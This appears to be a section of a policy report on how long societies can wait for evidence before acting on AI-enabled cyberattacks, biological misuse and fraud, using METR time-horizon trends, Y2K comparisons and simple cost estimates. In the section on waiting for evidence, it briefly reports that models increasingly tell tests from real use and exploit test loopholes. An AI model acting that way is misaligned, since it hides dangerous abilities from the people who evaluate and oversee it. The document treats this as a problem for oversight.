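For AI threats, the warning time depends largely on how fast models improve. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model has a 50% success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time.

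Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) in *m* months. METR (2026) had earlier estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

| Length of delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
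|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 102 times | 11 times |

A planner relying on the older figure would have expected a tenfold rise to take 23 months instead of 12. The pace may change again. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR could not establish what caused the acceleration at Anthropic, though it thought AI had probably contributed much of it.

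The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If that margin applies to the 3.6-month figure, horizons grow by a factor of 8 to 13 in a year. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That is about four months of progress at the current pace, so a developer using the horizon as a trigger could act about four months early or late.

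The longest tasks are the hardest to measure. In January, METR had recorded human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. A test also typically takes at least one or two weeks, and METR has not tested every important model.

Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure harm. Suppose an attack would take a skilled person eight hours. A model with an eight-hour horizon already succeeds about half the time, so a horizon ten times longer can at most double its success rate. For a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries, the same tenfold rise might multiply the success rate by thirty or forty. The harm also depends on how many people attempt attacks, how well their targets are defended and how much each successful attack harms the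 victim. Lewis (2026) makes a related objection in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has a reliable scale on which each step represents the same improvement.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 33 is about a year and a half of progress, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. This gap is a good reason not to read the table as a forecast for ordinary work, but it is less reassuring about attackers, who can try many targets and don't need an 80% success rate.

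The trend may not apply to biology or fraud. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily check answers and use them for training.

### Three AI threats against the six conditions

| Condition | Cyberattack | Biological misuse | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting brings useful information | Yes, but it dates quickly | Little, without deliberate tests | Yes, if victims and banks report it |
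| Lead time is shorter than warning time | For some ordinary software | No | No, but the response is quick |
| Losses are limited or reversible | Sometimes | No | Usually |
| Late starters can copy early ones | Yes, but attackers can too | Designs, but not doses | Yes |
| Threat does not adapt | No | No | No |
| Means of acting later are kept ready | Unevenly | Unevenly | Mostly |

None of the three threats meets the fifth condition. No historical threat in the first table involved an opponent who could study the defence and choose a way around it, although flu viruses do change. These cases may therefore make waiting look safer for AI than it is.

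### AI-found flaws as a new year 2000 problem

*Anthropic's Mythos is Here* (Mogull, 2026), written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, compares the large number of software flaws found by AI to Y2K, and the scale is similar. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws made public in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 in one monthly update, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install fixes. As in 1999, thousands of organisations run the same code, so they can share a fix, but each has to find where it uses that code and test the new version.

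Y2K also had a date after which most of the work could stop. Cloudflare's chief executive expects AI to keep finding critical flaws for years, according to TechSpot's *AI will keep uncovering critical software flaws for years, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026). VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, report that AI's supporters and its fiercest critics both expect cyber disruptions to become routine. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, saw signs in November that the surge in repairs had peaked. Torvalds and Cloudflare's chief executive could both be right, because a program has a limited number of old flaws, but programmers keep writing new code and stronger models may find flaws that weaker ones missed. A single emergency budget, like the one Congress approved for Y2K, does not suit work with no end date.

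The larger difference is that attackers also read repairs. In October 2026, several groups using an OpenAI model found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the plan was to distribute the repair before announcing the flaw, but the repair became public more than six hours early. One company had found the flaw independently the same night it heard something was coming. *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders' Patch Window* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that some operators in Europe and elsewhere took their sites offline.

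The Y2K rule compared the cost of a check with the expected harm *pH*, where *p* is the probability of a fault, and waiting did not change *p*. With attackers, *p* must include the chance that someone uses the flaw, which jumps when they can learn from a repair where to look. Fix on failure also becomes riskier because an intruder has good reason to avoid being noticed. The owner may then have a long, silent failure like the one in Sheffield, except that somebody is deliberately prolonging it.

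Installing every repair at once carries its own risk. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists seven outages in six days in November, including one that grounded every flight in the United States. All the organisations involved denied being hacked, and most of the outages came from upgrades or fixes that went wrong. Some of this could be coincidence, and organisations can be slow to admit an attack, but untested repairs are a plausible cause.

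Suppose an untested repair has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs $1 million. Testing can then save at most $20,000 on average. If each day without the repair carries a 0.1% chance of an attack costing $10 million, waiting costs an average of $10,000 a day, so testing justifies a delay of at most two days. If attackers are already using the flaw and the daily chance is 1%, it justifies less than five hours. These invented figures illustrate why a sensible delay for AI-found flaws may last hours or days, whereas Y2K managers could spend months on tests. Managers can stage the work within that time by installing the repair on a few machines first.

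Owners of ordinary software come closest to being able to wait. By the figures in the previous section, they need about two months to write and install a repair, and openly available models are four to seven months behind the best ones. They have this margin only for flaws that defenders find first and keep secret. Owners of industrial or old equipment have a smaller margin, and Mogull adds that many organisations do not know what software they run.

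These owners need general preparedness, such as tested backups and barriers between parts of a network. Mogull notes that Claude Mythos Preview found several flaws in the core of Linux but, after thousands of scans, could not use any of them to break in remotely because older protections blocked it. That evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests in April. By December, OpenAI's models had broken into a hardened test network, so it is hard to know how long such barriers will delay attackers.

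### Biological misuse

The main worry about biology is that AI could help someone with little training make a dangerous pathogen. Waiting for an attack would be a terrible way to learn how likely one is. Suppose a measure costs $100 million a year and would halve the damage from an attack that would otherwise cost $1 trillion. The measure is worth buying if the yearly chance of an attack is above 1 in 5,000. People would need about 15,000 years without an attack to be 95% sure, from that record alone, that the chance is lower than that.

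Deliberate tests are faster. Developers can compare how well novices do with and without a model's help. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. This is a weak finding, because the developers did not show that the models would help. But nobody can take back published model weights or a spreading pathogen.

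The strongest reason for doubt is that instructions are only part of the work. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* that an attacker also needs materials, special equipment and practical skill. Bengio and colleagues find it hard to assess how much these obstacles still prevent. Defenders can also act at each step of the work, for example by checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

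Such checks have to be in place before an attack. Once patients fall ill, a vaccine would take as long as it did in 2009, when it became widely available nine weeks after the epidemic peaked. An attacker could also pick a pathogen that no stockpile covers, or buy DNA from a supplier that does not check its orders. A country that introduces checks late therefore puts others at risk, whereas Italy's late start on Y2K probably harmed its neighbours very little.

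A vaccine against one imagined pathogen can reasonably wait, because buyers would probably pick the wrong pathogen. Masks, disease monitoring and factories that can make many vaccines can't be put off in the same way, yet governments have let these kinds of resources run down after past emergencies.

### Fraud

Fraud is much better suited to waiting. Criminals already use AI for scams and blackmail, so banks and police can learn from real cases. Most individual losses are small compared with those from a pandemic, and a bank can often refund them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) describes defensive AI that learns what normal activity looks like and flags phishing emails or unusual card payments as they happen. Such systems are less likely than a stockpile to decay unnoticed because banks use them every day.

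Criminals adapt quickly, but a bank can also change its rules quickly, and others can copy it. Fix on failure is therefore reasonable for many kinds of payment fraud, though not for a person who loses their life savings or whose fabricated intimate images spread online. Fix on failure also depends on people reporting what happened. Bengio and colleagues find that such harms are well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe they are is limited. Better reporting is a cheap first step, and without it people would learn much less from years of experience.

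### Positions on waiting for evidence

Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence dilemma, but their report deliberately makes no policy recommendations. It does say that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Flood planners never had this problem, because although a tide gauge can be wrong, the sea does not behave differently when it is measured.

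In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind defers work on some risks until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities, which might show that a worry was unfounded or needs a different solution. For severe harms, it rejects waiting for conclusive proof. The company expects to foresee the deferred risks in time as long as safety research speeds up alongside capabilities, but that condition is hard to check. If a protection takes a year to develop, researchers have to notice the danger while models' time horizons are still about a tenth of what they will be when the protection is ready.

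Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, than restrict AI companies over harms that have not yet occurred. They argue that limits on who can use a model depend on a single barrier, and that other developers can match the best models within months. They point out that the US government tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s and later gave up. They add that earlier automatic tools for finding flaws benefited defenders even though attackers could download them too. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more attention to adaptation as a complement to controls on AI systems themselves.

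The historical cases support much of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument for resilience, because general preparedness does not require guessing the threat. Its main weakness, which the cases also show and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, is that resilience needs money and cooperation from many organisations, and governments are often bad at securing either. New Orleans, for example, had still not finished its levees after forty years. Resilience also takes time to build, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can skip the slow process by which ordinary organisations adopt AI. That makes their comparison with older flaw-finding tools less convincing, because defenders had years to get used to those tools.

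In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the spread of that ability to everyone an "adaptation buffer". This buffer is a form of warning time, and governments should use it to strengthen their defences. Keeping the ability scarce for ever would not work, because the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly after someone first reaches it. But briefly delaying the release of models lengthens the buffer, and so does forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

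Toner and the two computer scientists disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. All three prefer stronger defences to permanent restrictions and accept that a short delay could help. The length of the buffer matters most, and Toner warns that it may be too short if AI advances very quickly, several threats arrive together or infrastructure proves hard to secure.

Agreeing in advance on what evidence will require action is a way to avoid both acting on guesses and waiting for disaster. Holden Karnofsky set out this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, its developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model. Anthropic's 2023 policy had already put a version of this into practice. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

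Thresholds for action have therefore spread widely, but the promised responses have proved fragile, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew its promise to pause. Karnofsky's if-then approach still specifies what evidence would change the plan, which nobody did in 1976. However, it needs tests that models cannot recognise as tests and someone other than the developer to enforce the response.

### Whether faster defences make waiting safer

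The best argument for waiting is that AI also speeds up defence. If models can write software patches and design vaccines in hours, more of the defensive work could wait until a threat appears. Preparing now might waste money on methods that next year's models will make obsolete.

How much this helps depends on which steps get faster. By the earlier estimate, an ordinary repair takes 14 days to write and about 45 to reach most users. If AI writes it in one day, the total falls from about 59 days to about 46, a reduction of 22%. Faster vaccine design would not shorten the six weeks that Moderna's two-dose course needs to take effect, and researchers would still have to test the doses on people and factories would have to make them.

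The slow steps can also get faster. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, moved its stable updates to a two-week cycle because AI was finding so many flaws. If AI wrote repairs in a day and all users installed them within two weeks, the lead time would fall to 15 days. That would leave a much better margin against models that take months to catch up, but it would still be far too slow for a flaw that attackers can use within hours. Attackers also benefit from faster AI, and they do not have to prove that their software is safe or works on every machine.

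Faster design therefore makes it more reasonable to put off design work, but not the slow steps that follow it. A government can wait until it knows the strain to decide a vaccine's exact design if it has already built the factory and arranged who will run the trial. A hospital can let AI write next year's software patches, but it has to find out now which of its machines can accept them.
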